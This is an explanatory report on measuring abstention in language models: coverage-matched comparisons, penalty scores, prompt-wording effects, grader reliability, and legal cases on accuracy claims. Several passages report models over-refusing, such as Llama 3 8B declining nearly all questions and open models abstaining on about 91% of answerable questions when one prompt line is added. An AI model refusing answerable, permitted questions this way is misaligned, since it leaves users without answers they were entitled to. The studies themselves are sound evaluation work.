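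An ROC curve plots a test's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. According to *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023), a classifier whose ROC curve lies entirely above another's is at least as useful, however much each kind of error matters. If the curves cross, there is no general conclusion about which classifier is more useful, even if one has a much larger area under its curve. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) links ROC curves to risk-coverage curves. If two models are equally accurate, one has the better ROC curve for telling right answers from wrong ones at every point exactly when it has the better risk-coverage curve at every point.

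When curves cross, Nadeem and colleagues suggest that someone who needs a certain accuracy pick the method that reaches it with the fewest rejections, and that someone who can accept only a certain number of rejections pick the most accurate method at that level. Studies increasingly publish such points. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested six language models on scientific claims and reported the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage alongside the area under the curve. Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area over only the relevant part of the range, which is also sensible if the researchers choose that part before seeing the results.

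### Comparing models at the same coverage

Many language models have no threshold to adjust. Their training determines when they abstain, so an evaluator sees only one level of coverage and one error rate, a single point rather than a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* gives the example of a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives more right ones, but this doesn't show which is better at abstaining, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

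The solution is to compare the two systems at matched coverage. If at least one has an adjustable threshold, the evaluator sets it so that both answer the same share of questions, then compares their error rates. Suppose a model with fixed behaviour answers seven of the ten questions above and gets five right, or 71%. At the same 70% coverage, the adjustable model gets six of seven right, or 86%. It is therefore more accurate at matched coverage, although its 60% accuracy at full coverage makes it look worse.

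*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* used this method to test TruthRL, which trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. At matched coverage, TruthRL made fewer errors than the same starting model with a confidence threshold, averaged over three models and three sets of factual questions. A model can have a lower error rate at the same coverage either because it answers more questions correctly or because it is better at choosing which answers to withhold, and the comparison separated these two reasons.

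| System | Share of withheld answers that would have been wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold on the probability of the answer's words | 59% |
| Threshold on agreement in meaning between repeated answers | 85% |
| TruthRL | 84% |

TruthRL was no better at choosing which answers to withhold than the stronger of the two confidence scores. Its remaining advantage came from better answers, since training corrected more than it spoiled, a net gain of about 5% of the questions answered. Anyone who saw only the error rates would probably have credited the model with better judgement about when to abstain.

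An evaluator can't match two systems' coverage if neither system can be adjusted. The comparison can still be conclusive if one system has both higher coverage and higher accuracy on the questions it answers. Withholding some of its answers at random would lower its coverage to the other system's level without changing its expected accuracy, so it would still be more accurate. But if one system answers more questions and the other is more accurate, the evaluator has to decide how bad an error is relative to an abstention.

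### Scores that charge for errors

A penalty score makes this decision explicit by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, where *t* is the threshold from Chow's rule.

| *t* | Points for a wrong answer |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −1 |
| 75% | −3 |
| 80% | −4 |
| 90% | −9 |

The penalty has this form so that the break-even point is exactly *t*. An answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

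*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* − *t*. The expected score is therefore positive when *p* is above *t* and negative when it is below. With a penalty of 4 points, answering has a positive expected score only if the model is more than 80% likely to be right.

The same algebra works for a whole test. If a model has coverage *c* and accuracy on answered questions *A*, its average score per question is

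*c* × (*A* − *t*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses a version without the division, in which a right answer earns 1 − *t* and a wrong one loses *t*. The average score is then coverage × (accuracy − *t*). Dividing by 1 − *t* changes the scale but not the ranking.

Under the formula, abstaining more improves a developer's score only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the lost coverage. For the ten questions, the best setting depends on the penalty.

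| | 4 answers (all right) | 7 answers (6 right, 1 wrong) | 10 answers (6 right, 4 wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points at *t* = 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Points at *t* = 50% | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Points at *t* = 80% | 4 | 2 | −10 |

Familiar measures are special cases of this score. At *t* = 0, it is the overall correct rate. At *t* = 50%, it is the net score (right minus wrong) that Artificial Analysis publishes for AA-Omniscience. As *t* approaches 100%, the penalty grows so large that the score depends almost entirely on the number of wrong answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention* concludes that any single score over all questions has to give an abstention some value between that of a right and a wrong answer, whether or not its designers chose that value deliberately.

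The choice of penalty can decide which model ranks first. The table shows how Gemini 4 Carbon (about 59 right and 5 wrong answers per hundred questions) and Claude Fable 5.1 (about 68 right and 22 wrong) score on AA-Omniscience under different penalties.

| *t* | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 25% | 57 | 61 |
| 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 80% | 39 | −20 |
| 90% | 14 | −130 |

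Claude Fable 5.1 gives 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 9/17 of a point. That corresponds to a *t* of about 35%.

Any model whose accuracy on answered questions is below *t* has a negative score, so it ranks below a model that never answers. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy on answered questions was about 76%, so its score at *t* = 80% was negative (−20). Someone who needs 80% accuracy should not use it at this setting, but the score doesn't show how well it would do with a stricter threshold for answering, or if the prompt had told it the penalty.

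Terven and colleagues report one result in which the improvement is visible without choosing a penalty, and another in which the penalty reveals a failure. They added a separate component to Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to judge whether each answer was good enough to release. They compared it with a simpler filter based on the model's own estimate of its accuracy, averaging over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The table below gives the results for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

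| | Simple filter | Trained component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 20.2% | 30.9% |
| Error rate on answered questions | 23.0% | 14.5% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | 15.6 | 26.4 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The trained component released about 11 more right answers per hundred questions than the filter and no more wrong ones, which is an improvement whatever the penalty for wrong answers. On a second set, NQ-Open, it again beat the filter, but its average score was below zero, so a system that always abstained would have scored higher. The answers it released were not reliable enough for the thresholds. Terven and colleagues had set its confidence levels using TriviaQA, and those levels probably didn't carry over to NQ-Open. They graded answers by exact match, which marks some valid answers as wrong, though a partial check by human reviewers supported the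 TriviaQA result.

Even a well-chosen score can't replace the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. At *t* = 50%, a model with 40 right answers, none wrong and 60 abstentions scores 40. So does a model with 70 right answers, 30 wrong and no abstentions. A hospital or a quiz website would want to tell these models apart, but couldn't do so from the score alone. Readers who have the counts can also calculate the score for any other *t*.

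Readers can calculate the numbers of right and wrong answers from two scores for the same set of answers. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 at *t* = 50% and 39 at *t* = 80%, a difference of 15 points. Each wrong answer loses 3 more points at the higher setting, so it gave 5 wrong answers and 59 right ones. But publishing the counts is easier and avoids rounding errors.

### Few answers, wide intervals

Low coverage also makes accuracy harder to measure, because an evaluator can calculate accuracy only from the answers the model gave. If it gave *n* answers and was right on a share *A* of them, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

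*A* ± 1.96 × √(*A*(1 − *A*) ÷ *n*)

The relevant figure is the number of questions a model answers, which is its coverage times the total number of questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and a model is right on 90% of those it answers.

| Coverage | Answers | 95% confidence interval for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 800 | 88% to 92% |
| 20% | 200 | 86% to 94% |
| 5% | 50 | 82% to 98% |

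Reducing coverage to a sixteenth makes the confidence interval for accuracy four times as wide. To measure 90% accuracy to within 2 points, an evaluator needs about 860 answers. At 5% coverage, that means asking more than 17,000 questions. A developer who describes a test as having "1,000 questions" makes the result look more precise than it is if the model answered only 50 of them.

The formula fails when there are no errors, because it then gives an interval of zero width. In the ten-question example, the model was "100% accurate at 40% coverage" based on only four answers. A model that was right only 47% of the time would get all four right about once in twenty attempts, so the result is compatible with accuracy that low.

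Accuracy can't be calculated at zero coverage, because it would be zero right answers divided by zero answers. Nadeem and colleagues use the convention that accuracy is 100% when a system rejects everything, which gives their curves a common end point. Terven and colleagues treat the error rate as undefined in this case, which is the better choice for a published claim because a system that never answers hasn't shown that it is accurate.

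Measures that divide by all questions avoid this problem. The model that answered 50 of 1,000 questions has an overall correct rate of 4.5%, with an interval of about 3.2% to 5.8%. The low coverage hardly affects the precision of this rate, but it makes the rate very low.

These intervals also assume that the evaluator fixed the threshold beforehand. If a developer tries many thresholds and publishes the one with the best result, part of that result is luck. Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing the threshold on one set of questions and measuring accuracy and coverage on another. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) examines software that identifies molecules from laboratory measurements. The study sets a target error rate, finds a threshold meant to achieve it, and reports the actual error rate and coverage on data held back for the evaluation.

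When two systems answer the same questions, separate confidence intervals can hide a real difference between them, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Terven and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 random samples, with replacement, from their questions and training runs, and recorded the difference between the two systems' scores on each sample. They used 99% intervals instead of 95% because they were making five comparisons, and each additional comparison raises the chance of a false finding.

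## Does an abstention rate describe the model or the wording of the test?

An abstention rate describes both the model and the wording of the test, but for small open models it describes mainly the wording. Adding one line to the prompt raised the average abstention rate of 12 such models from 20% to 91% on the same questions. Raising the confidence required for an answer from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Leading commercial models respond more to a stated confidence threshold, though still not enough, and the prompt's wording also has large effects on some commercial models.

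### Stating the reward for abstaining

A model can't adjust to an undisclosed penalty, so Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators use open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in each question. With a threshold of 75%, each question includes an instruction to abstain if the chance of being right is below 75%, and a statement that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. A wrong answer earns nothing. The break-even point is therefore 75%, the same as under the penalty score described earlier, which deducts 3 points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of zero, the instruction is never to abstain, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

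In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this on the full SimpleQA test with four leading models of the time. They report that abstention rose with the threshold in every case but one. The table shows the average score per question on the penalty scale. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) also gives the scores at the 75% and 90% thresholds, next to results for open models.

| Stated threshold | 0 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
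| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| A model that never answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the 75% and 90% thresholds, all four models scored below a model that never answers. They abstained more under the stricter rules but still answered far too often. The scores also set an upper limit on their accuracy. Because coverage can't exceed 100%, a model with a negative score *U* at threshold *t* was right on at most *t* + (1 − *t*)*U* of the questions it answered. For Claude Opus 4.5 at the 90% threshold, that is 0.9 − 0.101, or about 80%. The limit is 78% for Grok 4, 77% for GPT-5 and 75% for Gemini 3 Pro.

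The experiment also shows that accuracy under the usual prompt can depend on how often a model abstains. Without a stated rule, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 49%, a gap of 12 points. When the prompt told both never to abstain, the gap shrank to 4 points (46% and 50%). The published scores imply that Claude declined about a third of the questions without a stated rule. If its other answers stayed the same, it answered roughly a quarter of those correctly when told not to abstain. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so these figures are not a fair ranking of the four models.

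### When a safeguard looks worth adopting

Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer would adopt a method that reduces false answers. They used the consistency check mentioned earlier, in which the model answers the question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. Under the usual prompt, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%.

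Whether that looks like progress depends on the score. The table shows how much each model's score changed with the check, in points per hundred questions.

| | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −10 | +9 | +2 | +9 |
| GPT-5 | −7 | +23 | +1 | +12 |
| Grok 4 | −13 | +19 | +2 | +4 |
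| Claude Opus 4.5 | −3 | +7 | +1 | +3 |

The check makes every model look worse when scored on ordinary accuracy with no stated rule, but better when scored with an open rubric. Kalai and colleagues found the same result with open rubrics at thresholds of 75% and 90%, and they conclude that such rubrics would consistently encourage developers to adopt methods like this check.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The accuracy gains under a stated rule come from a different method. Because the rule forbids abstaining, the model picks the better of its two answers when they disagree instead of withholding both. A developer would have to build a system that switches between the two methods. The second column also shows that a penalty makes the check look worthwhile even when the model isn't told about it. Stating the rule mainly adds a test of whether the model can change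 its behaviour on request. The scores also don't account for the three model calls that the check requires for every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of open rubrics, which is that people seldom tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A test without a stated rule is therefore closer to ordinary use. A model could follow open rubrics perfectly and still guess freely when nobody mentions a threshold.

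### The line that names the reply

Moon, an independent researcher, asked in November 2026 whether a rise in abstention under an open rubric means a model is following the threshold. The main tests covered 12 versions of four open model families (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), from three stages of training and with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Further tests covered eight other open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

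Moon asked each model the same 500 factual questions several times, varying the stated threshold and, separately, adding or leaving out a line that allowed only the answer or "I abstain" as a reply. The table gives the percentage of questions on which models abstained.

| | No rule | 50% | 75% | 90% | No rule, with line | 50%, with line | 75%, with line | 90%, with line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
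| Average of the 12 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 53 | 54 | 59 | 53 | 88 | 89 | 92 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

The line raised average abstention by 71 percentage points at a threshold of 75%, and by 50 points when there was no scoring rule. The rule required more abstention as the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, but abstention fell by 0.8 points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. An abstention rate of 93% leaves little room for a further rise, but that can't fully explain why abstention didn't rise with the line. Four of the other models, including Phi-4, abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

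Other small changes had large effects. These are the 12 models' average abstention rates on the same 500 questions, with a threshold of 75% except where noted.

| Wording | Abstention rate |
| --- | --- |
| The rule, plus a request to keep the reply to a few words | 9% |
| A short paraphrase: answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10% |
| The rule as Kalai and colleagues wrote it | 20% |
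| The rule as points lost for mistakes | 24% |
| A paraphrase that gives "I don't know" as the reply and states its points | 35% |
| No threshold, only an instruction to say "I don't know" if the model doesn't know | 55% |
| The rule, plus the line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 91% |

A developer could therefore report almost any abstention rate for these models without changing the models or the questions. The line both names a way to abstain and restricts the form of the reply, and Moon's design can't fully separate the two effects. Naming a way to abstain probably matters more, because permission to say "I don't know" raised abstention, while asking only for brevity lowered it.

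A high abstention rate would be reasonable if the models could answer almost none of the questions, but they could answer more than they did with the line in the prompt. Moon instead applied the threshold outside the model. The model gave its best guess, and a second prompt asked whether that guess was correct. Moon converted the response into a probability using questions with known answers. The system then gave only the guesses whose probability exceeded the threshold.

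| Threshold | Coverage with the line | Accuracy with the line | Coverage, outside threshold | Accuracy, outside threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

As the threshold rises, coverage falls with the outside threshold, as it should, but hardly changes with the line. At 50%, the outside threshold gave about 33 right answers per hundred questions and the line gave about 6. However, the outside threshold requires questions that resemble those in the test and have known answers. When Moon set the probabilities using TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which contains many obscure facts, the system answered too often at 75% and scored below a model that never answers.

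### Decisions that contradict each other

An average can stay flat while individual decisions change, so Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question across thresholds. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that its answer is right. It should answer at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 75% and 90%. For any fixed estimate, it should never abstain on a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. An evaluator can count such reversals without knowing the model's estimate or whether its answers are right.

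The 12 models had reversals on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds from 50% to 99%. The share ranged from 1.4% for one version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the released version of OLMo 3. Moon notes that a reversal is not always a mistake, because the threshold in the prompt could change how confident the model is.

A model can pass this test without following the rule, because a model that declines every question has no reversals, and neither does one that answers every question. With the "I abstain" line, reversals fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions, mostly because the models were declining nearly every question.

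Random variation in a model's replies could explain some reversals, but Moon turned it off for the main tests. In a separate test with it on, Moon gave OLMo 3 each of 100 questions five times in identical words. All five decisions agreed on only 45 questions, although the overall abstention rate barely changed, from 69% to 66%. The overall rate was therefore much more stable than the set of questions on which the model abstained.

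A model might also break the rule because it misjudges its own knowledge. To check this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, repeated the rule and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The 12 models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. A cautious model whose decisions change gradually around the threshold would also score well below 1, but 0.04 means almost no response to the threshold. Qwen3-14B scored much higher, at 0.46, but its abstention rate on real questions with the line rose by only 3.4 points between the 50% and 90% thresholds.

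Training didn't solve the problem either. Moon trained OLMo 3 to answer or abstain correctly at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But asking either version for a short reply almost eliminated abstention. At a threshold of 75%, the share of questions answered rose from about 1% to over 90% in the first version and from about 5% to 93% in the second.

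### Who decides that a reply is an abstention

All these rates also depend on how the evaluator recognises an abstention. Moon mainly used an AI grader, which read each reply and judged whether it attempted an answer. The alternative was a phrase rule, which counted a reply as an abstention if its first sentence contained words such as "I don't know", "not sure" or "abstain". For one model, a version of OLMo 3 trained mainly by reinforcement learning, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the phrase rule counted 1% of the same replies. Moon did not establish which was more accurate.

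Two methods that give similar rates may count different replies as abstentions. These are the 1,000 replies of the released OLMo 3 at a threshold of 75%.

| | Phrase rule: answer | Phrase rule: abstention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI grader: answer | 234 | 64 |
| AI grader: abstention | 143 | 559 |

The abstention rate is 70% with the grader and 62% with the phrase rule, but the two disagree on 207 replies, more than a fifth of the total. The choice also affects the model's average score, which was −0.23 with the grader and −0.54 with Moon's alternative score. The difference in coding explains nearly nine-tenths of that gap.

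Moon checked the methods against 300 replies labelled by hand, with a second set of labels from an AI model to catch mistakes. The table shows how often each method matched the final labels.

| | 240 random replies | 60 replies on which the main grader and the phrase rule disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main AI grader | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| Second AI grader | 95.4% | 83.3% |
| Phrase rule | 83.8% | 10.0% |

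On a larger sample of about 3,300 replies, the two AI graders agreed 97.5% of the time on whether a reply was an abstention and 98.2% of the time on whether an answer was correct. Both used the same grading instructions, so they may share some errors. The main grader did less well on 100 replies from the training experiment, half of which Moon had picked partly because they were hard. It matched the labels on 89% of these replies, while the phrase rule matched the labels on 52%.

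These results favour AI graders, but in *MARO*, the study of Korean policy reports, a phrase rule matched human judgement more closely than an AI judge did. Neither method is better everywhere, so evaluators have to check whichever one they use against human labels on the replies being scored.

The "I abstain" line makes this task much easier. When Moon included it, the grader and the phrase rule disagreed on an average of only 0.4% of replies. But the line also caused most of the abstentions, so an evaluator who adds it gets a precise count that mostly reflects the line's own effect.

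Cut-off replies can distort the abstention count even further. One half-trained version of SmolLM3 scored +0.16 at a threshold of 75%, far above the −1.08 of the version from the next stage of training. The high score was accidental, because 99% of the model's replies hit the length limit and the grader counted many of them as abstentions. OLMo 3 Think, which reasons at length before answering, left 17 of 100 replies unfinished. It scored −0.43 when these were counted as abstentions and −0.94 when they were counted as errors.

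### Rewards and permission to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found similar effects in commercial models. Their April study compared a plain question with two other prompts on PopQA. One asked the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. The other, I-CALM, asked for a confidence level, set a score of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and added five principles about truthfulness and responsibility. The table shows coverage.

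| | Plain question | "I don't know" instruction | I-CALM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 29% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | over 99% | 70% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 0.2% | 45% |

A single instruction made Llama 3 8B, a small open model, decline nearly everything, but had a much milder effect on Gemini. Removing the request for a confidence level from the I-CALM prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 56% to 25%, and removing the points raised it to 76%.

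Zong and colleagues then made the models guess at the questions they had declined, which let them treat abstention as a diagnostic test for error. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the model withheld, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it gave. GPT-5 mini had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 47% with the "I don't know" instruction, and 64% and 81% with I-CALM. With the instruction, Llama had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0.6%, because it declined almost every question.

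GPT-5 mini responded oddly to the size of the rewards. In a version without the five principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100 should have made the model abstain unless it was almost certain, but the share of errors it withheld went from 48% to 47%. When the reward for abstaining was raised from 0.4 points to 40, the model withheld 78% of its errors. A right answer earned only 1 point, so a model that maximised its score would never have answered, yet GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of the right answers it had.

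This may be compatible with Moon's finding that raising the reward for abstaining barely changed behaviour. Moon suggests that whether the prompt offers such a reward matters more than its size. That fits most of the results, though an extreme value can still have an effect, as the 40-point reward did.

### Questions with no right answer

Every question in these three experiments has an answer, so a model that abstains has always failed to give it, even when abstaining was sensible. Wording also affects abstention on questions where declining is correct. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kim and Jung of multiple-choice questions with no valid option, in which an instruction to abstain changed the abstention rate more than the size of the penalty did. Zong and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, the test of unanswerable questions described in the first section, as evidence that general instructions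 can substantially change how often a model abstains.

A prompt that encourages abstention raises a model's score on unanswerable questions whether or not the model can recognise them. Suppose a test has 90 answerable and 10 unanswerable questions, and the prompt makes a model decline 91% of each kind. The model will correctly decline about 9 of the 10 unanswerable questions, but it will also decline about 82 of the 90 answerable ones. Only a difference between the two abstention rates shows that the model can tell the two kinds of question apart.

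Open rubrics need a change before they can include unanswerable questions. At a threshold of 75%, a model that correctly declines to answer such a question earns 0.75 points, the same as a model that skips an easy one. At a threshold of zero, the model is supposed to guess, so a correct refusal earns nothing. Some tests avoid this by listing refusal as a possible answer. Kalai and colleagues describe one in which a Christian and a Muslim both run from a bombing. The model has to choose who probably planted the bomb, and it gets full credit for the correct option, that nobody can know.

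### What carries over to frontier models

The leading models of early 2026 also fail to follow a strict threshold. At the 75% and 90% thresholds, the final versions of Moon's four main model families scored below a model that never answers, as did the four frontier models. Moon tested those families on 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, so the comparison is only approximate.

The frontier models generally abstained more as the threshold rose, while none of Moon's four models did so detectably between 75% and 90%. Size probably helps, since in the three families where Moon could compare a smaller and a larger model, the larger one responded more when the prompt supplied the probability. But larger models can still apply thresholds badly. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, abstained on 47% of questions even though the instructions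 set the threshold at only 10%.

It is less clear how much the "I abstain" line would change a frontier model's behaviour. Moon tested no frontier models, and Kalai and colleagues did not test that line. Under an "I don't know" instruction, GPT-5 mini's coverage was 29%, which suggests that the effect could be large, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's was 70%, which suggests that it varies between developers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests, and those may respond differently.

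In the earlier comparison with o4-mini, GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions under the usual prompt but almost none when told to guess. A reader who saw only one of those abstention rates, without the prompt, could badly misjudge how cautious the model is.

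## Do consumer and AI laws reach accuracy claims that hide abstentions?

Consumer law probably reaches these claims if customers would take an accuracy figure to cover everything they submit and the company doesn't tell them that its system often abstains. This is an inference from general bans on misleading claims. Two American settlements and the European Union's AI Act deal directly with accuracy figures for AI, but none of them explicitly requires companies to publish coverage. The AI Act's duty to declare accuracy will not apply before December 2027.

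Suppose the imaginary developer with the strict confidence threshold, whose system answered 40 of 100 questions and got 38 right, advertises it as "95% accurate" and adds nothing else. The figure is true of the answered questions, so the developer has broken a rule only if that rule also covers omissions.

### An error rate for hospital summaries

Pieces Technologies sells software that uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' records. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and a rate of "severe" hallucinations below 1 in 100,000. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000. To tell whether these were two claims or one, a hospital would need to know what "critical" and "severe" meant and what denominator Pieces had used.

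The Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company in September 2024. His office alleged that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. No court decided who was right. Rates this low are also hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

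Under the settlement, when Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI, it has to disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. The agreement lasts five years, although Pieces says the attorney general can end it after one.

This comes closer to addressing abstentions than a plain ban on false claims, because the method of calculation includes the denominator. In an earlier announcement, Pieces Technologies said it was on track for less than one severe error per million "summaries generated". A rate per summary generated leaves out any summary that the software declined to write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system drafts 1,000,000 summaries and 30 contain a severe error, a rate of 3 per 100,000. The company then withholds the 200,000 least certain drafts, which contain 25 of the errors. The remaining 800,000 have 5 errors, or about 0.6 per 100,000. The company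 can truthfully advertise "less than 1 per 100,000", even though doctors would have to write a fifth of the summaries themselves. There is no evidence that Pieces did this.

A company in that position could probably meet the disclosure duty by defining its rate as "severe errors per summary generated". On a stricter reading, the withholding step is part of the calculation, so the company would have to mention it too. Neither reading clearly requires the company to disclose how many drafts it withheld. The duty resembles the STARD item on indeterminate results, which requires a study to report how it handled those results but not how many there were. Texas law also bans deceptive advertising in general, and a hospital that expected a summary for every patient could argue that the claim was misleading because a fifth of the summaries were missing.

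### A detector with "98% accuracy"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, examined in more detail how Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, had tested its tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed on its website that the tool was 98% or 98.3% accurate, and it charged $49 a month for an unlimited subscription.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had neither built the underlying model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and published it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its accuracy figure from the students' results on academic text, but sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also published results for non-academic text.

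| Figure | What it measured |
| --- | --- |
| 98.3% | The advertised accuracy, based on academic text |
| 74.5% | The best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text |
| 53.2% | The share of AI-written non-academic text that the model detected |

The lowest figure, 53.2%, is a sensitivity and is correctly described in the complaint, but in the press release announcing the case the FTC called 53% the "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content. If the 53.2% sensitivity and the 74.5% accuracy came from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model's specificity was about 96%, since accuracy would be the average of sensitivity and specificity. The complaint's phrase for the tool's performance at detecting AI-written marketing copy is "barely better than a coin toss", but a coin toss would wrongly flag half of all human writing, and this model would have flagged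 about 4%. The advertised 98% was still far too high for everyday writing, but a regulator that can confuse sensitivity with accuracy in its own press release may not notice when a company's accuracy claim omits coverage.

The complaint defines accuracy as the number of correctly classified items compared with the total number "classified". This caused no problem for the students' model, which put every text into one of two categories. For a tool that abstains, the same definition would cover only the questions it answered, and the imaginary developer's 95% would be correct. But the FTC tied the definition to a model with two categories, so there is little basis for treating it as a rule for tools that abstain.

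Workado's product, however, highlighted sentences in red if they were likely to be AI-generated, green if they were not, and orange if they were in between. An orange sentence resembles an intermediate test result. The complaint describes the colours but doesn't discuss how orange sentences should count towards accuracy, and the case didn't depend on that question.

### What the FTC's order requires

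The FTC's final *Decision and Order*, issued on August 21, 2025, bars Workado from making any claim, express or implied, about how well its detection products work unless the claim is "non-misleading" and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for it. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order imposes no fine.

Two of these conditions matter for a "95% accurate" claim that omits coverage. The evidence condition is easier to meet, since a sound test would support the figure for the texts the tool classified. The other condition, that the claim must not mislead, depends on how customers understand it. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, an omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their decision. A customer who pays for a detector and gets no verdict on 60% of texts could easily argue that the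 claim misled them. At 96% coverage, as in the trial of the retinal screening system IDx-DR, leaving out the coverage figure would probably not matter.

The FTC's reasoning against Workado supports this interpretation. The company took an accuracy figure that others had measured on one kind of text and advertised it for another. A developer who measures accuracy only on the questions its system answered, and advertises it for all questions, does something similar. But a short qualification, such as "on texts our tool can classify", might make the claim legally honest even if the developer never discloses how many texts the tool can classify.

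The order's record-keeping rules are more specific. For any evidence it relies on, Workado has to keep:

- the test data and protocols, with the reasons for its choice of methods and metrics
- the categories used in the evaluation, and how many items fell into each
- its reasons for thinking the test data suit the product's expected use
- statistical analyses, including confusion matrices, which are tables of a system's outputs against the correct answers

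If a future Workado product could return "unable to tell", a full confusion matrix would have a row for it, like the extra row that Simel and colleagues proposed for medical tests in 1987. An FTC official could demand these records, receive them within 10 days and calculate coverage from them, but customers have no right to demand them.

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a statement on its web pages about the evidence for each claim, no later than a day after making the claim. Neither the April draft of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) nor the final version contains that requirement, though both refer to it by name. The references look like leftovers from an earlier draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the FTC to make Workado publish its tools' performance on its website,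 and two groups asked for independent testing. The FTC declined, replying that the existing provisions were adequate.

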